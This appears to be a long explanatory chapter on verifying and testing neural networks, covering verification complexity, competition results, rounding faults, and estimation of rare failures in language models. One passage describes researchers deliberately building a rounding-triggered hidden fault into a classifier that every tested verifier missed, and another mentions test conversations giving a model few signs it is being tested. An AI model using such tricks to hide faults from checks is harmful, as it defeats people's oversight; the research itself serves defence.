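The ReLUs make verification difficult. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that, without them, a network computes a linear formula plus a constant, and each verification question is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. With ReLUs, exact verification is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues showed this by turning 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about a network.

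A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", each with three parts. The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, so "not b" is 1 − b. The example clause becomes:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

Each clause has the value 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of these values over all m clauses, so it can reach m exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below m would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

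The construction must also rule out fractions, because setting every input to 0.5 would make every clause equal to 1. One solution is to add an output for each input a, ReLU(ε − a) + ReLU(a − 1 + ε), for a small ε. This output equals ε when a is 0 or 1 and is smaller for any value in between, so the specification can require it to equal ε. The original proof required only that it lie between 0 and ε, which also allows an input of 0.5. Sälzer and Lange repaired the argument and showed that verification remains this hard with one hidden layer and a single output.

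They also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that a claimed counterexample is quick to check. Given which ReLUs are on and which are off, a linear program can complete the check. Verification is therefore quick when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex proved property 3 with an average of about 1,240 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of ReLU states. Often, only about a tenth of the ReLUs had to be split.

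*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that some networks with one hidden layer remain hard to verify when every weight and bias receives random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The hard cases therefore do not all depend on weights with exact, artificial values. Soltanalian adds that this does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the theory whether a given proof will take a second or a year, and usually has to run the verifier to find out.

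The number of inputs matters as well as the number of ReLUs. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output, and at most n nodes in each hidden layer divides its input space into at most roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) regions and is linear within each. For the small network this bound is 2², which matches its four combinations of signs. One hidden layer of 100 nodes gives about 10,000 regions with two inputs, but about 10²⁰ with ten. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) showed that in the worst case, again under a standard assumption, no method can do much better than checking the regions one by one. The exponent also grows with the number of layers, so a proof can be hard for a deep network even if it has few inputs.

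### Training a network to be easier to verify

A network can be robust and still be hard to prove robust. Wang and colleagues tested a digit classifier that had been trained to resist attacks. An attacker who could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range failed on 76.5% of the images. The verification method CROWN proved robustness for only 1% of the images. Branch and bound raised this to 70.5%, at an average of 21 seconds per image.

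Developers can instead train the network so that quickly computed bounds are enough to prove the requirement. At each training step, they bound the outputs over a small region around each example and adjust the weights to improve the worst result those bounds allow. The bounds consist of simple arithmetic on the weights, so the usual training methods apply. Developers can use CROWN-style linear bounds for this, or zonotopes, as in the tool CORA from the Technical University of Munich.

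This usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary inputs. For example, the small network's outputs never exceed 2, so it already meets the requirement, but training on the interval bound would penalise it because that bound is 4. Multiplying every output by 0.625 would reduce the bound to 2.5, and interval propagation would then prove the requirement. But the output at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would fall from 2 to 1.25, and if 2 was the right answer, the network would now be wrong there. Training a real network can find better compromises because there are many more weights to adjust, but it still gives up some useful behaviour to satisfy a bound that is stricter than the requirement.

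Whether a proof is worth the loss of accuracy depends on what the proof is for. If a controller's outputs must stay within a hard limit, a small loss of precision may be acceptable. In a medical classifier, each percentage point of accuracy lost means more wrong answers for ordinary patients, while the proof may cover only tiny changes to each image.

Developers can also choose a design that is easier to analyse. Froese and colleagues studied networks whose output is a convex function of the input, meaning that it curves only upwards. A computer can quickly calculate one common measure of how fast the output of such a network can change. However, the restriction to convex functions rules out many tasks.

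### Choosing a method

Each method suits some combinations of network, inputs and requirement better than others.

| Situation | Method to try |
|---|---|
| Few inputs, perhaps five or ten, as in many controllers | Split the input ranges, and use linear bounds or reachable sets on each piece |
| Images or other inputs with many values | Compute linear bounds on a GPU, then split on the ReLUs |
| A small network whose requirement linear bounds leave open | Mixed-integer programming, or a solver such as Marabou |
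| Smooth activation functions such as tanh | Linear bounds with lines chosen for that function |
| A controller in a loop with a machine | Reachable sets, computed one time step after another |
| A requirement that compares two runs, such as monotonicity | Join two copies of the network into one and verify that |
| A network too large for splitting to finish | Linear bounds alone, or retraining for easier verification |

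Joining two copies of a network doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues tried this method to check a form of robustness that covers all inputs at once, and it succeeded only on small networks. For very wide networks, a verifier may run out of memory before it runs out of time. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 nodes take up about 4 gigabytes before the verifier has computed any bounds.

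It usually makes sense to start with the check that takes the least compute. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV first simulates a fixed number of inputs, since a single failure shows that the network violates the requirement. If it finds no failure, it tries coarse reachable sets, then more precise ones, and finally the exact calculation where that is possible.

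## What proofs cover in practice

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) measures how much the methods in the previous section can prove. In July 2026, thirteen tools competed on 3,373 problems in the main track. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 requirements and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. The tool combines the linear bounds and ReLU splitting of the CROWN family, and it has won every edition since 2021. It had more competitors in 2026 than in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools.

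Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers found no wrong answers. Stony Brook's older tool, nnenum, which won in 2020, came eleventh.

### How the competition works

Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines that cost the same to rent. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time has no penalty. A tool that guessed would gain points only if it was right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a set of 12 problems the same weight as a set of 1,080.

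The tools have become much faster on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system. Its 186 problems originally took from seconds to days each, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all 186 within that limit. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47, and the winner often took about two seconds per problem.

A score of 94% does not mean that engineers could prove 94% of the requirements they care about. Competing teams propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the main track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24, although in several it removed problems that were easy for its own basic method. Some of the remaining problems are still easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then linear bounds, solved 46% of the track without splitting.

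A problem also counts as "solved" when the answer is a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the requirement. On safeNLP, the benchmark built from questions to chatbots, the winner solved all 1,080 problems, but 662 of its answers were counterexamples.

### Network size and difficulty

The number of parameters (weights and biases) is a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed. These are α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks from 2026:

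| Networks | Parameters in each | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of small image | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Generators of road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
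| VGG-16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tool proved every requirement on VGG-16, an image classifier and by far the largest network here, but each proof covers only images very close to one photograph. When the permitted changes to an image are small enough, few ReLUs can switch between on and off, so the verifier has few cases to check separately, however many weights the network has.

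The drone network has only 275 parameters, but just two of the thirteen tools proved any of its requirements. Those requirements cover whole regions of the drone's possible states, and ReLUs can switch on and off within those regions.

The vision transformers were designed with only two or three layers because transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are difficult to verify. They classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Even with networks this small, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 requirements undecided, though each input value could change by only 1/255 of its range.

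The difficulty comes from attention, the part of a transformer that computes how much weight each piece of the input gives to every other piece. An attention head computes a score for each pair of pieces by multiplying quantities that both depend on the input. It then converts the scores to weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Both steps are nonlinear, and a verifier loses precision on each when it treats linked values as independent. Suppose two scores lie between −1 and 1 and are always equal. The first weight is then always 0.5, but a verifier that treats the scores as independent would allow anything from 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12 to 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88.

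Network size can still matter when other things are equal. For one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, Konstantin Kaulen trained standard and wider versions of image classifiers for provable robustness. On one task, the wider network was more accurate on ordinary images (85.4% against 83.5%). But with 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved it robust on fewer images (60.3% against 66.0%) and left more undecided (14.3% against 6.6%). When the permitted changes to the images were four times as large, width made almost no difference.

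Memory is another limit, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* addresses it by dividing the work between two GPUs. One method divides both the weights and the matrices that hold the linear bounds. It cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on a network with over a billion weights but only one hidden layer. Its bounds are looser on deeper networks. A second method stores half the weights on each GPU and assembles each layer only when the calculation reaches it. It saves less, 34–39% of peak memory on wide networks, but gives the same bounds as a single GPU. This method completed a proof for an image classifier with 3.8 million parameters. During splitting, however, the adjustable slopes for each node take up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights helps least on problems that need the most splitting.

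### Language models

The larger of the two vision transformers has 76,000 parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, over two million times as many. Some later open-weight models have more than a trillion.

Researchers have begun to prove facts about parts of small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies the 124-million-parameter, twelve-layer version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The GPT-2 results concern attention patterns in the first two layers. For the second layer, the researchers examined twelve attention heads at eight positions in each of five text samples, for a total of 480 queries. For each query, they tried to prove that a property of the attention pattern holds for every input within a small distance of the sample. At a distance of 0.001, their method proved 47.9% of one type of query, while CROWN proved 0.2%.

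The method uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides. An attention score is a product, so a polynomial describes it more closely than a straight line does. The full zonotope would need about 590,000 terms for each score, so the researchers calculate the bounds directly from the score's formula, which takes about a second per sample. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies ordinary zonotopes to language models with the tool CORA, which helps the method scale but leaves some answers "unknown". Proofs about attention in two early layers can help researchers check an explanation of how a model works, but they don't limit what the model writes.

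A proof about the model's answers would have to cover a huge number of texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and observe its answers may have to try them all in the worst case. The paper argues for input sets with a precise structure, such as a regular language (a set that a simple search pattern can describe, like all dates in the form 2026-12-05).

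A weighted automaton can stand in for the transformer. It has a finite number of states, and each token moves it to a new state and contributes a number to the result. Model-checking programs can analyse finite structures like this without listing every text. A proof about the automaton applies to the transformer only to the extent that the two agree.

Developers could instead limit how fast the model's output may change as its input changes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues against relying on this. The limit applies to distances between lists of numbers, which may not match differences between texts. Estimates of how fast the output can change also become more pessimistic with every layer. Finally, the limit would rule out the sharply focused attention that a model needs to follow exact rules.

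### Wrong verdicts

Unlike a counterexample, a "proved" verdict usually comes with no evidence that a user can check, so the user has to trust the verifier. In 2026 the organisers penalised eight of the thirteen tools in the main track for wrong verdicts, counting together false proofs and counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. The winner had one wrong verdict, nnenum had 58 and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955, which its author attributes partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

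The penalties may undercount false proofs, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and reject a "proved" verdict only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 requirements, compared with the winner's 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. But the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The results do not show whether ACT has a better method for transformers or a bug.

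Another tool, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports "proved" if the range it finds meets the requirement, without attempting a proof. Its author describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited SobolBox with 204 of them and penalised it only twice, so its guesses easily passed the 15-in-16 threshold. An engineer who needs a proof should therefore check how a tool works as well as its score.

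Two benchmarks have answers known in advance. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic problems into networks, using a construction like the one behind the NP-completeness result. Half of the problems have a solution. Four tools got all 100 right, while SuperSimple received 14 penalties. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, to expose verifiers that report false proofs. The winner's only penalty came on one of SoundnessBench's 60 problems, and NeuralSAT received eight penalties on that benchmark. In 2026 the organisers still scored both benchmarks by comparing the tools with one another, but they plan to explore using the known answers.

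### Rounding and the deployed network

Some disagreements arise because computers round numbers. Suppose a requirement caps an output at 2, and the output's true maximum is 2. At the input that produces this maximum, one machine may compute 1.9999999 and another 2.0000002, so the same input is a counterexample on only one of them.

Earlier competitions tolerated small violations of the specification, so one tool could correctly prove a requirement while another earned points for a "counterexample" to it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if its input lies exactly within the specification and its output breaks the requirement on one fixed software set-up. If the output is within 0.0001 of breaking the requirement, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the result does not count against other tools.

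Verifiers usually prove statements about an ideal network that uses exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed how different the two can be. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while in 64-bit arithmetic it equals 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1 in both.

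The team added a node that computes a sum of this kind to a classifier of handwritten digits, and used its output to switch on a hidden fault. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version, running on a GPU, scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten, because the batch size can change the order of the additions. All eight verifiers the team tested missed the fault that depended on precision.

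The researchers built these faults deliberately, knowing how the network would run. Rounding errors in an ordinary network are far smaller, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier research that they are large enough to invalidate many proofs. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision, rounding and order of operations in the deployed system, and making the verifier follow them exactly. That may be practical for an aircraft computer that runs one fixed program. It would be much harder for a cloud service that uses several kinds of GPU, and Szász and colleagues suspect that covering every possible order of operations is NP-hard.

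Engineers could also verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003, so a monotonicity requirement that holds for the formula fails for the program. The team ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters, after establishing the right answers, in some cases by trying every possible input. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the code and a wrong one on 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

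### Proof certificates

A proof certificate records the steps of a proof so that a much simpler program can check them. For the small network in the previous section, a certificate for y ≤ 2.5 could list the three parts into which the verifier divided the input square, with a short derivation for each. In the part where both ReLUs are on, the derivation would be that y = 2x₁ and x₁ ≤ 1, so y ≤ 2. The checker would use exact fractions to confirm that the three parts cover the whole square and that each derivation is correct. The check would not depend on how the verifier chose the splits.

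The competition's organisers aim in the long term to require certificates for all "proved" verdicts. Certificates would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, because users could trust its results without reviewing its AI-written code. They may be very large, though, because a certificate for a branch-and-bound proof would need a derivation for every part that remained at the end. A certificate also applies only to the ideal network unless the checker models the deployed arithmetic. Such a certificate would expose a bug in the verifier but not the hidden faults that Szász and colleagues built.

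### Control loops

The ARCH competition has a separate category for control loops, in which each output affects the next input. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe this category as complementary to VNN-COMP. In 2026, it had four participating tools and 12 benchmark problems. The organisers warn that the choice of problems may favour some tools.

Loops are difficult to verify because any looseness in the bounds carries over to the next step. Suppose x is a machine's position relative to its target, and starts between −1 and 1. At each step the controller outputs u = 0.5x, and the new position is x − u, so the distance to the target halves. After ten steps the machine is within 0.001 of the target. In the first step, interval propagation puts u between −0.5 and 0.5 but does not record that u depends on x, so it puts x − u between −1.5 and 1.5. The computed range grows by half at every step,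 and after ten steps it extends to about 58 on either side of the target.

A verifier that tracks how u depends on x gets a much tighter bound. If it can show that u is always within 0.1 of 0.5x, a distance of at most r becomes at most 0.5r + 0.1 after one step, and the bound settles at 0.2. It settles because the controller brings the machine closer to the target at every step. If each step instead multiplied the distance by 1.1, the same error of 0.1 per step would grow to about 1.6 after ten steps and more than 16 after thirty. Splitting the starting states into smaller sets reduces the error, but is practical only when the state consists of a few numbers.

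Engineers can avoid following the loop through time by finding a region of states that the machine never leaves once inside. If one step from any state in the region always ends inside it, and the region contains no unsafe states, a machine that starts there stays safe indefinitely. The verifier has to check only one step, but from every state in the region.

In VNN-COMP's cersyve benchmark, a trained network defines the region, and the designers join this network to the controller and a model of the machine to make one larger network. In 2026 three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Each machine's state consists of only two to six numbers.

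## Testing and estimating how often a component fails

Most learned components are too large or too loosely specified for a proof, so engineers have to test them. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that engineers can fix their causes, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a component will fail in use. A set of tests can be good for one purpose and poor for the other. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers the failure rate by 0.2 failures a year, ten times as much as removing 100 of these rare faults.

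### Coverage criteria

Debug testing needs a way to choose inputs. Code coverage is uninformative for a network, so *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's nodes whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. The full set of 10,000 test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the nodes in three classifiers of handwritten digits. The DeepXplore program searched for inputs that raised new nodes above the threshold and also made several networks trained for the same task disagree. When networks disagree about the class of an image, at least one is wrong, so the program can detect an error without anyone labeling the image.

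Later criteria were more detailed. As *TensorFuzz* (2018) explains, k-multisection coverage divides the range of values that each node produced during training into k parts and counts how many parts the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage checks whether the tests push each node above and below set limits. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also evaluates a neural-network version of MC/DC, the aviation measure.

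Neuron coverage turned out to be a poor measure of how well tests find faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that tests built for higher coverage exposed fewer defects and used inputs that were less natural. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found no significant difference in quality between networks retrained on adversarial examples designed to raise coverage and networks retrained on ordinary adversarial examples.

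In the two-node network from the section on proofs, the single input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0 activates both hidden nodes, so neuron coverage is 100%, but three of the four linear regions remain untested. Errors in a real network usually come from combinations of values across many nodes, so tests can activate every node without producing the combination that fails.

### Searching for failures

Engineers who have a network's weights can search for failures directly. A gradient attack calculates how the score for the right answer changes with each input value, then moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the score. Suppose the score is 2a − b and the attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. Lowering a by 0.1 and raising b by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.3. A deep network is only roughly linear around any one input, so stronger attacks take many small steps within the permitted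 range and recalculate the gradient after each one.

*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often conclude a model is robust because an attack found no bad input, although the attack may have missed one.

For a controller, the dangerous input is often a sequence of events. Simulation-based stress testing runs the controller in a simulator while a search program chooses the disturbances, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or another aircraft's turns. In 2015 Ritchie Lee and colleagues applied one such method, adaptive stress testing, to the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The method rewards the search program for causing a collision, and rewards it more if the disturbances were likely. Without that extra reward, the search would tend to return encounters that combine too many unlikely disturbances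 to be realistic. In a board game, a trained opponent can search for failures instead. Simulators can be wrong, so engineers need to check whether each failure could happen in reality.

All these searches need a way to recognise a failure. Metamorphic testing compares the outputs for related inputs, so an engineer does not need to know the right answer. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same result for 40° and 140°. The cruise-level network should not recommend a higher altitude for a heavier aircraft if nothing else changes. A network that steers a car should choose almost the same angle when light rain is added to the picture. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes early research that tested driving networks on transformed images. Researchers have since compared a chess program's evaluations of equivalent positions.

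Such comparisons can reveal large faults. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, altered the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. However, a component that gives the same wrong answer to both inputs passes a metamorphic test. The expected relation can also be wrong. For example, a tester might expect mirroring a picture of a road to reverse the steering angle, but mirroring also puts the traffic on the other side of the road.

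### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a component has passed n tests and failed none. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 3 failures in 10,000 uses, or 300 a day at a million uses a day. One failure in those tests would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000.

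The same reasoning applies to a system that runs continuously. With λ failures per hour, the chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), so testers need about 3/λ failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ. Civil aviation usually limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one in 10⁹ flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years, and any change to the software would restart the count.

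Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot measure reliability at the level life-critical software requires. They also examined reliability growth models as a possible way around the problem. These models fit a curve to the times between failures as programmers remove faults, and then extend the curve. Butler and Finelli found that they still need far too much testing.

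The other way is redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testers can establish the individual rates by running each program for about 300,000 hours without a failure. But they cannot establish that the failures are independent, because measuring how often both programs fail together takes as long as measuring any other event that rare. Independence is especially doubtful for learned components, since many of the adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues made for one network also fooled networks trained on different data.

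Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what an observer should believe about a system that has not yet failed. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand. To justify confidence in a billion hours, the observer would need very strong evidence from somewhere other than testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood again found that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

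Testing is still useful for showing modest levels of reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Showing that a component fails no more than once in 10,000 uses takes 30,000 tests without a failure, which a simulator might finish overnight. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support assistant that must keep serious failures below 2.5% of conversations about billing disputes. By the zero-failure formula, 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough. The arguments from 1993 apply to systems whose failures kill people, and the case for relying on testing alone weakens as developers give a component more authority.

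### Assumptions behind the bound

The 3/n limit holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose testers check 10,000 chatbot replies, 100 from each of 100 conversations. An early mistake in a conversation may affect the later replies. If all the replies in a conversation pass or fail together, the testers have only 100 independent results, and the limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100.

A test record also applies only to the version that produced it. For a language-model service, Zhao says the version includes the developer's standing instructions, document search, filters and request routing. A provider can change any of these without changing the model's weights.

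Finally, the test inputs must match real use. Engineers describe real use with an operational profile, which records how often each kind of input occurs. If O(x) is 1 when the component fails on input x and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is the probability of x, the failure rate is the sum of O(x)P(x) over all inputs. The same component can therefore have different failure rates for different users. In an evaluation that Zhao describes, the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get wrong answers about 13% of the time. Someone with the opposite mix would get them about 41% of the time.

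Gokavarapu and colleagues derive a limit on the effect of a mismatch:

average loss in use ≤ average loss in testing + ρL

The loss measures how bad each output is, from 0 to 1. The distance ρ is how far the test inputs would have to move, on average, to match the real ones, and L limits how fast the loss can change as an input moves. If the loss in testing is 0.01, ρ is 0.02 and L is 5, the loss in use is at most 0.11. If L is 50, the bound is 1.01, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Provable values of L are often large for deep networks. The formula also assumes that the right answer to each input has not changed.

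### Using the operational profile

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine an operational profile with evidence about robustness. They divide a classifier's possible inputs into small cells, then estimate how often real inputs fall into each cell and what share of the inputs in it the classifier gets wrong. If 90% of real inputs fall into cells with an error rate of 0.1% and the rest into cells with an error rate of 2%, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%.

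Testers can check a classifier on new inputs without labelling them if they divide the input space into cells smaller than the gap between classes. Every input in a cell then has the same right answer as any labelled example in that cell. Researchers have applied this method to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. Dividing the input space is much harder for text, because two sentences can look almost the same and need different answers.

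### Estimating rare failures

Random tests measure rare failures inefficiently. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly 10 million random tests. Importance sampling reduces this number by testing failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in use, then giving those results less weight to compensate.

For example, suppose 1% of the questions put to a component mention a particular fraction, and it fails on 2% of those and on no others. The true failure rate is 0.02%, so 10,000 random tests would find about two failures. If testers instead take half of the 10,000 questions from those that mention the fraction, they will find about 100 failures. Each of these failures gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, because such questions make up 1% of real use and 50% of the tests. The estimate is 100 × 0.02/10,000, or 0.02%, but its typical error falls from about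 70% of the true rate to about 10%.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that language models' failures do cluster in this way. They changed the names and numbers in arithmetic word problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b-low, an OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, involved the fraction 2/7. On one version, the model multiplied 84 by 2/7 and got 12 instead of 24.

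The team's program starts with random questions and repeatedly shifts toward the names and numbers that have produced failures. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling for the same precision. It could also distinguish between models that all scored above 99.9%. On one problem, the estimated failure rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b-low and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

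The program can shift its choices only after it has found some failures. Kim and colleagues excluded model-problem combinations with too few failures to measure, and most of their estimated failure rates were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The results show that testers can measure rare failures with much less effort, but they do not extend to the failure rates that aviation requires.

A language model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next with the same prompt, because it usually chooses each token at random, weighted by probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least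 one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the team made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activations. They drew answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's. A harmful answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to produce counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer.

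Rewording one request to the model Phi-4 without changing its meaning raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. Ordinary sampling could not confirm the smaller figure, but it did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. The method requires access to the model's weights. It also relies on another language model to judge the answers, and that model's mistakes cause errors in the estimate.

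*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that uses only a model's answers to estimate how often it writes extremely long or repetitive text. RareTrap approaches these rare outputs in stages. For example, it might send the model a set of prompts, keep the 10% with the longest answers, create similar prompts whose answers are at least as long, and repeat the process with the new set. If three stages each keep 10%, and half of the answers in the final set exceed the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.5 = 0.0005.

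RareTrap produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. However, it builds its prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, so the prompts do not resemble what users write. The estimates can be used to compare models fairly on the same artificial prompts, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses adaptive sampling, but searches a model's internal activations instead of its prompts.

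### Forecasting failures before release

A developer who has 1,000 test prompts may want to know how badly a model will behave on the worst of 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces a particular harmful behaviour. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest score grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The team fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

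In one study, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the worst result were that close, and 34% were too low. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, and attackers can break that assumption by changing their approach.

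OpenAI tests its models on recent conversations with real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut a conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These conversations give the model few signs that it is being tested.

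The team compared its forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations. The real frequency of 13 kinds of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall for 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right for 7. But the simulation's predicted rates were barely more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

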